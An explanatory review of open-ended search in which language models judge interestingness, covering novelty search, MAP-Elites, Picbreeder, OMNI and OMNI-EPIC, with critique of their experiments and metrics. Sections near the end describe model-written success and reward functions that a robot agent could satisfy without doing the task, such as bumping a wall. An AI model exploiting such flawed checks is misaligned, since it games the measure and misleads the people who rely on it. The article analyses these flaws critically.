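# Open-ended search with language models as judges of interestingness

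## Why search without an objective needs a judge

In computer science, search means looking through a large set of possible solutions for good ones, as when a program tries thousands of robot designs to find a fast robot. Most search programs have an objective, which is a score, fixed in advance, that measures how well each candidate does what the user wants. The program proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and alters those to make the next batch. Evolutionary algorithms do this with a population, in which high scorers become parents and their offspring are randomly mutated copies of them.

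Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no final goal at which it stops. Biological evolution is the usual example, and people often add mathematics, art and technology. But a program without an objective still has to decide which candidates to keep, because most of what random variation produces is worthless. Researchers first used formulas or human judgment to make that decision. Since 2023, several groups have instead prompted language models to rate or compare candidates for novelty, interest or quality. A model used this way is called a language-model judge.

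### How a fixed objective can mislead

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a woven finger trap to illustrate deception, where following the score leads a search into a dead end. The trap tightens when the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer first has to push their fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

Their main experiment used a simulated robot in two-dimensional mazes. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the network with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with tiny networks and gradually adds parts to them. In the objective-driven runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that ran toward the goal, so a robot stuck in one of them could outscore a robot partway along the correct route.

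Objective-driven search solved that maze in 3 of 40 runs. Selecting parents at random did about as well, with 4 of 40. Novelty search, which rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40. Both objective-driven search and novelty search solved the easier maze in every run, but objective-driven search needed about three times as many trials on average (56,334 against 18,274).

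### Novelty search and quality-diversity search

Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. It keeps an archive of past finds and asks how crowded the neighbourhood of a new candidate is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population, and dist is a measure of difference the researcher chooses. The score ρ is the average distance to those neighbours. A candidate whose score passes a threshold joins the archive.

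Suppose a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops, k is 2, the threshold is 4, and the archive holds (0,0), (3,0) and (10,0). For simplicity, this example ignores the current population. A robot that stops at (1,0) is 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5, which is too low to enter the archive. One that stops at (3,4) is 4 and 5 units away, so it scores 4.5 and is added. A robot that stops at (3,5) would have scored about 5.4 before that addition, but it now has a neighbour 1 unit away and scores only 3. The reward for reaching an area therefore falls as the search explores it. Lehman and Stanley use this to answer critics who say that novelty is just another objective. They argue that novelty, unlike an ordinary objective, doesn't set a particular place for the search to reach.

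Pure novelty search is indifferent to whether a find is any good. Quality-diversity search puts merit back in, by dividing the space into kinds and keeping the best candidate found of each kind. The standard version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with robots. The user picks a measure of performance, say speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. The features form a grid with one cell for each combination. After filling some cells with random designs, the program repeats a short loop:

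1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise discard it.

A tall heavy robot therefore never competes with a short light one, and the program ends with a map of the fastest robot it found for each build. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot is possible or because the search never found one.

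### Stepping stones and Picbreeder

Ignoring a distant goal can help a search reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) state their hypothesis in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." A search reaches a distant goal through stepping stones, intermediate finds that make later ones reachable, and these often look nothing like the goal. Humans, for example, bear little resemblance to their flatworm ancestors. A search that selects for resemblance to the goal discards such ancestors, whereas one that keeps whatever is different might keep them, even though nobody knows at the time which ones will matter.

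In support they ran both kinds of search on 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them and coped better as the mazes got harder. It had limits too: few mazes with a shortest route above 80 steps yielded reliably to any method. So the hypothesis is a claim about how objectives fail, and it gives no assurance that novelty will arrive at any particular place. (Later experiments, with language models that write programs, have tested it on different ground.)

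The best-known case of people steering such a search is Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, which Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder*. Each picture came from a small network that computed the shade of each pixel from its position. Visitors bred new pictures by picking the ones they liked from a batch, and the program mutated those pictures' networks to make the next batch. Visitors could publish a result, and anyone else could "branch" it by continuing to breed from it. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures, the product of more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of them branched from an earlier one. The average picture was the result of about 151 generations of breeding, about 20 of which came from a single sitting.

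Nobody told the visitors what to look for, so their own interest guided the search, as a score does in ordinary search. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, note that the vast majority of pictures such networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting ones. They succeeded partly because they could change their minds. If an egg mutated into something like a teapot, a user could pursue the teapot.

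Popularity was a useful hint about which pictures would lead to top-rated ones, but it missed many of them. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture did. Yet most top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, which is a reason to keep unpopular pictures. That majority is to be expected, though, because only about a tenth of all pictures were top-rated.

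Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, made six Picbreeder pictures targets for the same algorithm. They scored candidates by how closely they matched the target, with a population ten times as large and up to 30,000 generations. Users had reached one of the pictures, the Skull, in 74 generations, by way of pictures that resemble a crescent, a donut and a dish. With the Skull as the target, all 20 runs failed, as did every run toward the Butterfly and the Warp. The algorithm reproduced the Eye in one run and the two simplest pictures in 14 and 11 of 20 runs.

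Woolley and Stanley argue that a better matching score would do even worse, since it would give the early ancestors even lower scores for not looking like the target. Their argument is convincing for evolution by small mutations but less so for search in general. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) point to later work in which quality-diversity search helped and gradient descent (adjusting all of a network's weights together toward the target) worked well on a network whose layout was given in advance.

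The Skull example also relies on hindsight, because users found it once and the experiment does not show that they would find it again. Woolley and Stanley largely concede this, and say that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting pictures, whichever ones they are. That is reasonable, but it means the search succeeds only if someone finds the pictures interesting.

### Why formulas for novelty fail

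People are slow judges, and a formula would be much more convenient, but a formula can reward useless novelty. In the same maze experiments, when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for objective-driven search. A robot could leave through the gaps in a slightly different direction each time, reach a new spot in the empty space outside and be rewarded without learning anything about mazes.

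Another of their tests suggests that the size of the behaviour space was not the problem. In the closed maze, they described each robot by 200 positions along its path, which makes 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search still solved the maze consistently. The search was hurt by a supply of easy differences that led nowhere, and a badly chosen description also hurt it. When they treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, successes fell to 11 of 40. Someone has to know beforehand which differences matter, which is easy in a maze because the researcher can look at it from above.

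Noise causes a related failure. An agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may keep watching television static, because static is always unpredictable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) discusses such "stochastic traps" as a known hazard of curiosity based on novelty alone.

Both failures are instances of Goodhart's law, which *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". MAP-Elites prevents some of the cheating, since a trivial variant lands in an occupied cell and is kept only if it outperforms the solution already there. But the user still has to supply features and a performance measure that a program can compute. This is easy for a robot's weight, but it is hard to see what formula would capture a poem's genre or merit.

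### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness in a way that rules out the static. A system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer sees the products one at a time and tries to predict later ones. The expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products is L(t, T).

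- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is coming.
- **Learnable:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Having seen more always makes a given product easier to predict.

Plain static isn't novel, because once the observer has worked out the odds for each pixel, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

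Whether a system's output is novel and learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learn from them, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge would see nothing new. The observer also determines what is interesting by choosing which errors count. For example, a student reading research papers cares about the method and ignores the font.

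This definition is clean, but it mostly moves the old difficulty into the choice of observer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is slightly different and perfectly learnable, but a person would call the activity pointless. The definition can rule it out only if the observer already considers the position of a fork not worth predicting. The definition also covers an unending sequence, so an experiment can show at most that a system stayed open-ended for as long as someone watched.

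For practical purposes, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most. Because people cannot inspect every candidate, the researchers suggest a "proxy observer" inside the system to steer it toward what the outside observer would find novel and learnable. They name language models as possible proxies. Unlike the observer in the definition, which learns from every product, a language model with fixed weights has access only to the search history in its prompt.

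### A model in place of the people

Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model should have absorbed the notion of interestingness from the enormous amount people write about what they find interesting or boring, and that it can apply this notion on request even where nobody can define it. This would remove the need to write a formula, but Goodhart's law would still apply because the model's verdict is also a measure. A search that optimizes for that verdict long enough may find candidates that the model rates highly but no person finds interesting. Judging and exploring may also be different skills, since Picbreeder's users had to recognize a good picture but also get bored with it and move on.

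Earle and colleagues tested the substitution directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models (language models that also take images) in place of its users. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions in each run. When the models could choose when to publish, they did so quickly and quit, so the researchers fixed each session at 20 generations. The archives filled with dozens of insignificant variations on the same forms, and the models kept branching from the same images.

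The model was nearly as good as people at finding recognizable things, but hardly better than chance at making its archives visually varied. Its archives scored 0.087 on a measure of how well an archive depicts 1,824 common objects, compared with 0.089 for the human archive and 0.080 for random choices. On visual spread, they scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the humans and 0.612 for random choices.

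Giving the model a personality drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 for each session made its pictures more varied. These archives scored slightly higher than the human one, 0.734 to 0.730, on a measure based on the variety of the pictures' captions. But 10–20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, unreadable patterns, which Earle and colleagues liken to images crafted to fool a neural network. As before, a formula for variety gave a high score to output that was close to noise.

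The word "judge" covers three separate jobs, and Picbreeder's users did all of them. They chose what to try next when they picked parents or a published picture to branch from. They filtered what the archive kept when they published or abandoned a picture. They measured the result when they rated published pictures. A language model can take over any of these jobs without the others. In OMNI, for instance, it chooses which tasks an agent practises.

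A mistake has different consequences in each job. A poor choice of what to try wastes some computing time, and the next choice can make up for it. A poor filter does more lasting harm because a discarded candidate has no descendants, and a judge that undervalues odd-looking candidates will discard the very stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley had in mind. Bad measurement doesn't affect the search, but it misleads people who read the results. If the same model both filters the archive and grades it, a bias in its judgments will shape what the archive contains but won't show up in the grade.

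## OMNI: a language model chooses which tasks an agent practises

OMNI is short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". Zhang and colleagues built it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a reward when it succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Their agents had far more tasks than they could usefully practise, so a program had to pick the next one. OMNI first uses a formula to estimate which tasks the agent is ready to learn, then uses a language model to judge which of these are interesting. Without the second step, an agent could keep practising learnable but pointless tasks indefinitely, such as rearranging silverware.

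### Finding tasks the agent is ready to learn

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, developed the formula at OpenAI for an agent that had to fetch items in the video game Minecraft. They object to the simpler rule of practising whatever the agent gets right some of the time, because a middling success rate can have causes other than partial learning. For instance, jungle wood exists only in jungles. An agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time will succeed at most 20% of the time, even after learning the task perfectly, and the simpler rule would keep choosing that task for practice.

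They therefore measure learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The program tests the agent on every task at regular intervals. A single test is noisy, so the program keeps two running averages for each task and updates them after each test:

recent = α × latest result + (1 − α) × previous recent

gradual = α × recent + (1 − α) × previous gradual

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the averages move. Suppose α is 0.1, and an agent that has always failed to collect coal suddenly starts succeeding half the time. After one test, the recent average is 0.05 and the gradual one is 0.005. After ten tests they are about 0.33 and 0.15, and after fifty about 0.50 and 0.48. The gap between the averages grows at first and then closes, even though the agent still fails half the time. If the success rate on a task never changes, whether because the task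 is impossible or because the agent has already mastered it, there is no gap.

Before taking the difference, the program reweights both averages to favour tasks the agent is only starting to learn. With the setting Kanitscheider and colleagues used, the reweighting simplifies to:

f(p) = 9p / (1 + 8p)

Learning progress is then the size of the gap, |f(recent) − f(gradual)|. A rise from 10% to 20% success becomes a gap of about 0.19, while a rise from 60% to 70% becomes a gap of about 0.02. The early improvement therefore counts roughly eight times as much. This weighting suits the aim of learning many tasks passably instead of a few very well.

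The formula ignores the sign of the gap, so a task the agent is forgetting scores as high as one it is learning. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried counting only improvements, and their agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, when it got better at finding saplings, the program assigned more sapling tasks, so the agent spent its time above ground and its mining skills decayed.

Zhang and colleagues added a correction that normalises each success rate by that of an agent acting at random on the same task, so that lucky successes aren't counted as skill. The program then converts learning progress into sampling weights, which set how often the agent practises each task. The tasks with the most learning progress get most of the practice.

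### What the language model adds

The language model's prompt lists tasks the agent already does well and gives a few worked examples of choosing interesting tasks. The model then predicts which of the remaining tasks people would typically find interesting to learn next. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt OMNI for a software library, describes a procedure that starts from the task with the highest success rate and sorts the others by whether they are interesting for an agent that can already do that one. Whether a task is boring therefore depends on what the agent has learned. Collecting two pieces of wood may be a sensible task for an agent that has never collected any, but a dull one for an agent that collects wood reliably.

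The program multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all have the same learning progress and a starting weight of 1, the interesting tasks would get 15/105 of the practice, or about 14%, without the judge. Multiplying by 0.001 cuts the boring tasks' total weight from 90 to 0.09, which raises the interesting tasks' share to 15/15.09, or about 99%.

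The multiplier is not zero, so a task judged boring can still be selected, but in this example each one comes up only about once in 15,000 draws. If the model wrongly calls a useful task boring, the agent will hardly ever practise it unless the model changes its judgement. The judgement can change as the agent learns, so the error is less permanent than discarding a candidate from an archive.

The learning-progress formula and the language model are worth combining because they fail in different ways. The formula uses the agent's actual results but doesn't take a task's purpose into account. The language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people consider worth doing, but it can't predict from a task's name whether this particular agent is about to learn it.

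### Crafter and BabyAI

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues removed the enemies and the need for food, and kept the 15 of the game's 22 tasks that were unrelated to survival. They defined all 15 as interesting, including collecting coal, placing a furnace and making an iron pickaxe.

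They then added two kinds of distractor. Ninety were boring tasks that only repeated an interesting one, such as collecting several pieces of wood, with a separate task for each number from two to ten. Another 1,023 represented tasks far beyond the agent's ability. These existed only as labels, and the program counted every attempt at them as a failure.

The judge was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 and the best available when they ran the experiment. For each way of choosing tasks, they trained 10 agents from different random starting points for 100 million steps. A later experiment used GPT-4 in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball", sometimes by way of a locked door. Zhang and colleagues report these numbers of tasks learned:

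| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all 105 reachable tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Uniform sampling did badly because about 91% of the practice went to tasks that no agent could complete. Only 105 of Crafter's 1,128 tasks were reachable. Learning progress removes most of that waste without a language model and accounts for most of the gain in the total, from 4 tasks to 55. The language model accounts for the rest, and its contribution is clearest on the interesting tasks, where the count rose from 9 to 14.

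OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, even though they seldom practised them. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals leaves about 68 learned repeats for OMNI and 46 for learning progress alone. This is probably because advanced tasks in Crafter require doing the simple ones several times. An agent that has to make tools must keep gathering wood, and so learns "collect five wood" as well. The repeats were therefore redundant, as the judge had classified them, in the sense that the agents didn't need separate practice to learn most of them.

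These numbers come from the game, which records whether the agent has collected the coal. The game is an exact scorer, a program that determines whether the agent succeeded without relying on anyone's judgment, including the language model's. If GPT-3 had chosen badly, the table would show that the agents learned fewer tasks. That makes OMNI better evidence than an experiment in which the same model chooses the candidates and grades the outcome.

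### How much judgment did the tasks require?

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an oracle that applied the researchers' own division of tasks into interesting and boring. Agents trained with GPT-3 did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle. This shows that, by the researchers' standard, GPT-3 made few mistakes that hurt training. The comparison doesn't test whether that standard was a good one, because the oracle used it too.

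GPT-3's prompt also included examples of that standard, which labelled numerical repeats of a mastered task as boring. All 90 boring tasks in the main experiment were numerical repeats, so GPT-3 only had to extend a pattern from the prompt to new materials and tools. That is useful, but a much smaller achievement than working out what people find interesting.

The researchers also built a simpler filter from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences of similar meaning. The filter didn't ask a language model which tasks were interesting, but it matched GPT-3 when the distractors were numerical repeats. "Collect three wood" is so close to "collect wood" that measuring similarity is enough to filter it out.

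They then made the distractors harder. In one variant they added compound tasks, which combine simpler ones, and GPT-3 beat the embedding filter. This is stronger evidence for the language model than the main result, because a compound task can be worded quite differently from each of its parts and still teach nothing new, and recognizing that takes some grasp of what the tasks involve.

In another variant, the researchers added synonyms, so that the same task appeared under different wordings. GPT-3 made errors on these until the researchers corrected its prompt by hand. Such a correction works only if someone already knows the right answers and notices the errors. This was possible in Crafter, with 15 tasks and a known list of distractors. An open-ended search has no such list, and similar errors might go unnoticed for a long time.

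GPT-3 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are long out of date, and current models would probably handle these synonyms without help. But using a better model would not make the main experiment a much better test of judgment, because GPT-3 was already close to the oracle. The experiment would need harder tasks to distinguish a good judge from an adequate one.

Sullivan and colleagues raise a different doubt, about the formula that the judge was supposed to improve. They reimplemented learning progress and OMNI in the original Crafter training code and matched the original success rates. They then tried a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on a task. This score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to zero for tasks the agent always fails or always completes. It is similar to the rule that Kanitscheider and colleagues had rejected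 because of cases like the jungle wood.

In Crafter, the simple score did significantly better than learning progress. Sullivan and colleagues then added OMNI's language-model filter to two versions of the simple score, and neither improved. So the filter may have helped in OMNI at least partly by compensating for a weakness in the learning-progress formula. But their training runs lasted 10 million steps instead of 100 million, so the filter might still help later in training, when an agent has mastered more tasks and has more repeats to choose from.

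The researchers could not test OMNI in the other three games they studied because it needs tasks that can be described in words. In those games the program chose among numbered levels or maps, and a language model cannot tell whether level 147 is interesting. The researchers also suspect that Crafter makes methods of this kind look better than they are, because learning one task there immediately makes the next one learnable. Most of the methods they tried did poorly outside the environment each was built for.

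### Household tasks without a fixed list

In Crafter the researchers supplied every task. Zhang and colleagues also built a version for an endless supply of tasks and tried it in AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional simulator for household robots. Here GPT-4 had two jobs:

1. It proposed new tasks in plain language, taking account of how the agent had done on earlier ones, and aimed for tasks that were both interesting and within reach.
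2. It wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each task. The agent received its reward when this check succeeded.

The second job is necessary because nobody can write a reward for a task that doesn't exist yet. In this environment too, OMNI did better than uniform sampling and learning progress alone.

A program still gave a definite score, but GPT-4 wrote the program, so it might not match the task's description. If GPT-4 proposed putting a clean plate on the table and wrote code that checked only for a plate, an agent that delivered dirty plates would get full marks. Crafter's scoring doesn't have this weakness, because its rules predate the judge. The successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model write the code for the environments as well.

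An endless supply of tasks is also a problem for the first half of OMNI, because measuring learning progress requires repeated tests on every task. Kanitscheider and colleagues had already warned that this becomes impractical when there are very many tasks. *MAGELLAN* (2025) offers one way around the problem. Its agent is itself a language model, with an added module that learns how goals are related in meaning and uses this to estimate the agent's progress on each one. The agent mastered every goal in a large set this way. Language models can therefore help estimate what an agent is able to learn, as well as judge whether a task is worth learning.

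### Redundancy and foresight

Zhang and colleagues want OMNI to do much more than filter out repeats. They point out that people often sense that something will be useful long before they know what for. Children at play acquire skills they will need later, and scientists explore new areas whose benefits nobody can foresee. If language models have picked up this sense from human writing, Crafter and AI2-THOR are only two of many places it could be used. The researchers think the approach could eventually help AI systems choose their own next tasks and so improve themselves.

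The argument is reasonable, and the compound tasks give it some support, but foresight is a different skill from spotting redundancy. A judge can see that "collect six wood" adds little to "collect five wood" by looking only at what the agent has already done, but it has to predict where an odd and apparently useless task leads to see that the task will matter later. The 15 interesting tasks included real stepping stones, since an agent needs some of them to reach others, but the researchers had classed all 15 as interesting from the start. GPT-3 never had to pick an unpromising stepping stone from among many varied tasks that led nowhere.

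Crafter would also be an easy test of foresight. Its tools and materials are based on those in Minecraft, which players have described at length online, so a model that named the right next step might be recalling a Minecraft guide.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theoretical terms. Most formal measures of interest, including learning progress, are calculated after the agent has trained. The paper argues that a useful criterion must be "prospective", meaning that it should use past experience to predict how much an agent will gain from something before the agent trains on it. The gain here is compression progress, or how much more briefly the agent can describe what it has observed. In OMNI, the language model could play this role because it rates tasks before the agent practises them. *Discovering Temporal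 Structure* (2025), an overview of research on agents that break long tasks into parts, describes OMNI as a notable attempt but still considers a general measure of interestingness an open question.

Crafter's exact scoring would let researchers test the judge's foresight directly. They could give the judge a varied set of tasks, without deciding beforehand which are interesting, and record its choices. They could then train separate agents on each task and measure which tasks made later ones easier to learn. A judge with foresight would have picked those tasks more often than a filter that only compares descriptions.

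## OMNI-EPIC: a model writes the tasks, their rewards and their tests

In OMNI's main experiment, the researchers wrote the list of tasks and the game Crafter provided the scoring. *OMNI-EPIC*, by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, uses a language model for both. The model proposes a task, then writes a Python program that builds an environment for it, gives the agent rewards and checks whether the agent succeeded. "EPIC" stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".

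Writing tasks as programs is meant to widen their range. Crafter can't include a ball game, for example, but a program can in principle set up anything that a computer can simulate. Faldor and colleagues use the term "Darwin Completeness" for the ability to generate any possible learning environment. They acknowledge that their system falls short, because all its programs run in one physics simulator, PyBullet. The agent controls a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forward or back, turn either way, jump or do nothing. It can push objects but can't pick them up.

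### One task through the loop

The archive starts with three tasks: crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. It then stores the description and code of every task that an agent learns or fails to learn. In one run, for example, task 4 added a bridge with both gaps and moving segments.

First, the program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five learned and five failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code. Task 4 builds on two bridges that agents had already learned to cross. The seed bridge has gaps of 2 metres, and the bridge in task 1 has five segments that rise and fall but no gaps between them.

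Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, then reads the retrieved tasks and proposes a new one in words. Its instructions are to choose a task that the robot can learn with its current skills and that is novel, useful, creative or surprising. OMNI-EPIC doesn't use OMNI's learning-progress formula, so the model has to use the earlier successes and failures to guess what the robot can learn. In this example, it combined the two bridges into one with six moving segments and 1-metre gaps.

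The same model turns the description into code. For task 4, the code places the platforms, moves the segments, rewards the robot for staying up and getting closer to the far side, and ends the attempt if it falls. If the code doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model for repair, up to five times, then drops the task.

A second judge, GPT-4o, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. Claude saw only a few archived tasks, so it may have repeated one that it didn't see. Faldor and colleagues liken this step to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the literature. The standard is easy to meet, because a task can qualify for any one of several reasons, such as being novel, creative, fun to watch, useful or not too easy.

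An agent then trains on the task for 2 million steps, which takes about an hour on two GPUs. Each task gets its own agent, which starts as a copy of the one that learned the most similar earlier task. For task 4, that was the agent from task 1.

Finally, a success function, which the model wrote along with the environment, checks whether the agent has done the task. It is separate from the reward, which gives the agent partial credit along the way. The task 4 agent passed, and the new bridge entered the archive as a learned task.

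When an agent fails, the model revises the code, for example by changing the rewards or simplifying the world, and training starts again. If the agent still fails after a set number of attempts, the system archives the task as a failure, and it can influence later proposals. In the same run, an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks involved no pushing. After another agent failed an obstacle course, the system produced an easier one with fewer obstacles.

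### What the runs produced

The longest run lasted 200 iterations but trained no agents. To save computing time, the program counted every task as solved. The tasks branched out from the seeds to include football with moving obstacles, deliveries to marked places, journeys over difficult ground, a dodgeball arena, and a restaurant where the robot sets and clears tables.

Assuming success hides the fact that the robot could not have done some of these tasks. The restaurant task involves stacking dishes and another involves lifting a heavy ball, although the task generator's published prompt rules out carrying and stacking. In a third task, the robot must put bricks, metal and wood into separate bins, but the bins are coded as solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The code counts a piece as sorted once the robot has touched the piece and the piece has then touched the right block. The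 run is therefore evidence of how varied the model's proposals were, but it provides little evidence about whether they would make a usable curriculum.

Faldor and colleagues point out that the seeds contained no moving platforms, buttons or levers, while many later tasks did. But at least some of these apparent inventions were already in the prompts, which included sample environments. One had a boat that moves when the robot presses a button, and another had a door that opens when the robot touches a lever.

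Five shorter runs did train agents. In the run shown in the paper, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected 1 as uninteresting. Reusing earlier agents helped. When the researchers repeated the training with the same number of steps but started every agent from scratch, the median share of tasks learned fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. So the archive supplied stepping stones, at least in the sense that practice on one task made related tasks easier to learn.

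The researchers also changed the task generator's prompt in three further runs. When they filled it with randomly chosen archived tasks instead of similar ones, agents learned only 5 tasks. When they left out failed tasks, agents learned 7, and the model kept proposing tasks similar to ones agents had already failed. When they removed the instruction to keep tasks learnable, agents learned none.

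The last result suggests that a model asked only for interesting tasks will propose ones that are too hard. But the replacement prompt also asked for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which would make tasks harder in any case. The paper shows one run for each change, so the exact counts don't mean much.

### When the success function is wrong

All the counts of learned tasks depend on success functions that a language model wrote. The researchers had also tried showing a vision-language model snapshots of the robot and asking whether the robot had succeeded, but found the models of the time too inaccurate. To check the success functions, they showed 50 people videos of the robot with the task descriptions. The people's judgments agreed with the functions 72.7% of the time.

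That is a lot of disagreement for a detector that replaces a game's exact scoring. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people judged the robot successful. In the displayed run, 16 of the 22 tasks that agents attempted counted as learned, which is the same 72.7%. If people judged the robot successful at that rate, a detector that passed every attempt would have agreed with them just as often.

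The published code shows how such disagreements can arise. In task 25 of the displayed run, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success function checks only whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would pass.

In task 23, the robot must knock down a tower of ten blocks, each 1 metre high, and leave none stacked. The function accepts the result if the highest block is at most 1 metre above the lowest. A block sitting on another is about 1 metre above it, so the robot could pass with some blocks still in stacks of two.

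Errors can also make a task harder. On the bridge in task 4, the robot should succeed when it reaches the end platform, which is 3 metres wide. But the code requires it to come within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre, apparently because the model used the platform's thickness in the formula instead of its width.

Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success function is harder to exploit than the reward, because the agent isn't trained on it. This helps only if the two functions have different flaws. In task 25 they share a flaw. The reward includes a 10-point bonus for the first touch of the wall, so training would encourage the behaviour that the success function wrongly accepts.

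### Counting cells and counting solved tasks

The researchers tested whether the archive and the judge matter by comparing the full system with two reduced versions on two measures. One version had no archive. The other had no model of interestingness, so its prompt didn't ask for interesting tasks and it skipped the second judge.

The first, cell coverage, measures how varied the tasks are:

1. An embedding model turns each task's description and code into a long list of numbers.
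2. A standard statistical method (principal component analysis) reduces each list to two numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between tasks as possible. These give the task's position on a map.
3. The researchers lay a grid over the map, 50 cells by 50, and count the cells that contain at least one task.

Two nearly identical tasks usually fall in the same cell, so they count once. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version when each was run three times without training agents.

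The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05, Mann-Whitney U test), but three runs of each version are too few to support that. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of the full system beat every run of a reduced version, the exact p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, one-sided and 0.1 two-sided. The reported figure presumably comes from an approximation meant for larger samples. The difference may well be real, but this test is weak evidence for it.

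The version without an archive was also easy to beat. The researchers set the task generator's randomness to zero, so the model should give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar failure in an agent that sets its own tasks. When the agent doesn't record a finished task, it proposes the same one again in the next run.

The second measure builds on one from Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*. Their system, POET, invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers and trains agents on them at the same time. They wanted a number that would keep rising for as long as the system produced something new. ANNECS, the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", counts an environment if it meets two conditions:

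- It was neither too hard nor too easy for the agents when the system created it.
- An agent eventually solved it.

ANNECS-OMNI adds a third condition, that a language model judges the task interesting compared with those already solved. Suppose agents solve 20 tasks, 3 of which were too easy from the start, and the language model judges 2 of the others uninteresting. ANNECS is then 17 and ANNECS-OMNI is 15. In five runs of each version with agent training, the full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions on both counts, and its ANNECS-OMNI count was still rising when the runs ended.

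### A yardstick that shares the judge's blind spots

ANNECS-OMNI is a circular test of the judge. One language model is prompted to propose interesting tasks, a second removes those it judges uninteresting, and the measure then counts the tasks that a language model judges interesting. If such models tend to classify a new setting as a new challenge, the score will keep rising as the archive fills with old challenges in new settings. The measure also puts the version without the judge at a disadvantage, because that version was not designed to meet the condition the measure adds.

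The extra condition in ANNECS-OMNI made no difference for the full system. The language model called every learned task interesting, so ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical. Faldor and colleagues present this as a success, but a model that approved nearly everything would produce the same result, so the check gives no information about the system.

Plain ANNECS is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is interesting. The full system also won on that measure, so the circularity doesn't fully explain its advantage. But ANNECS still depends on the success functions, so a robot that bumps into a wall can add to the count.

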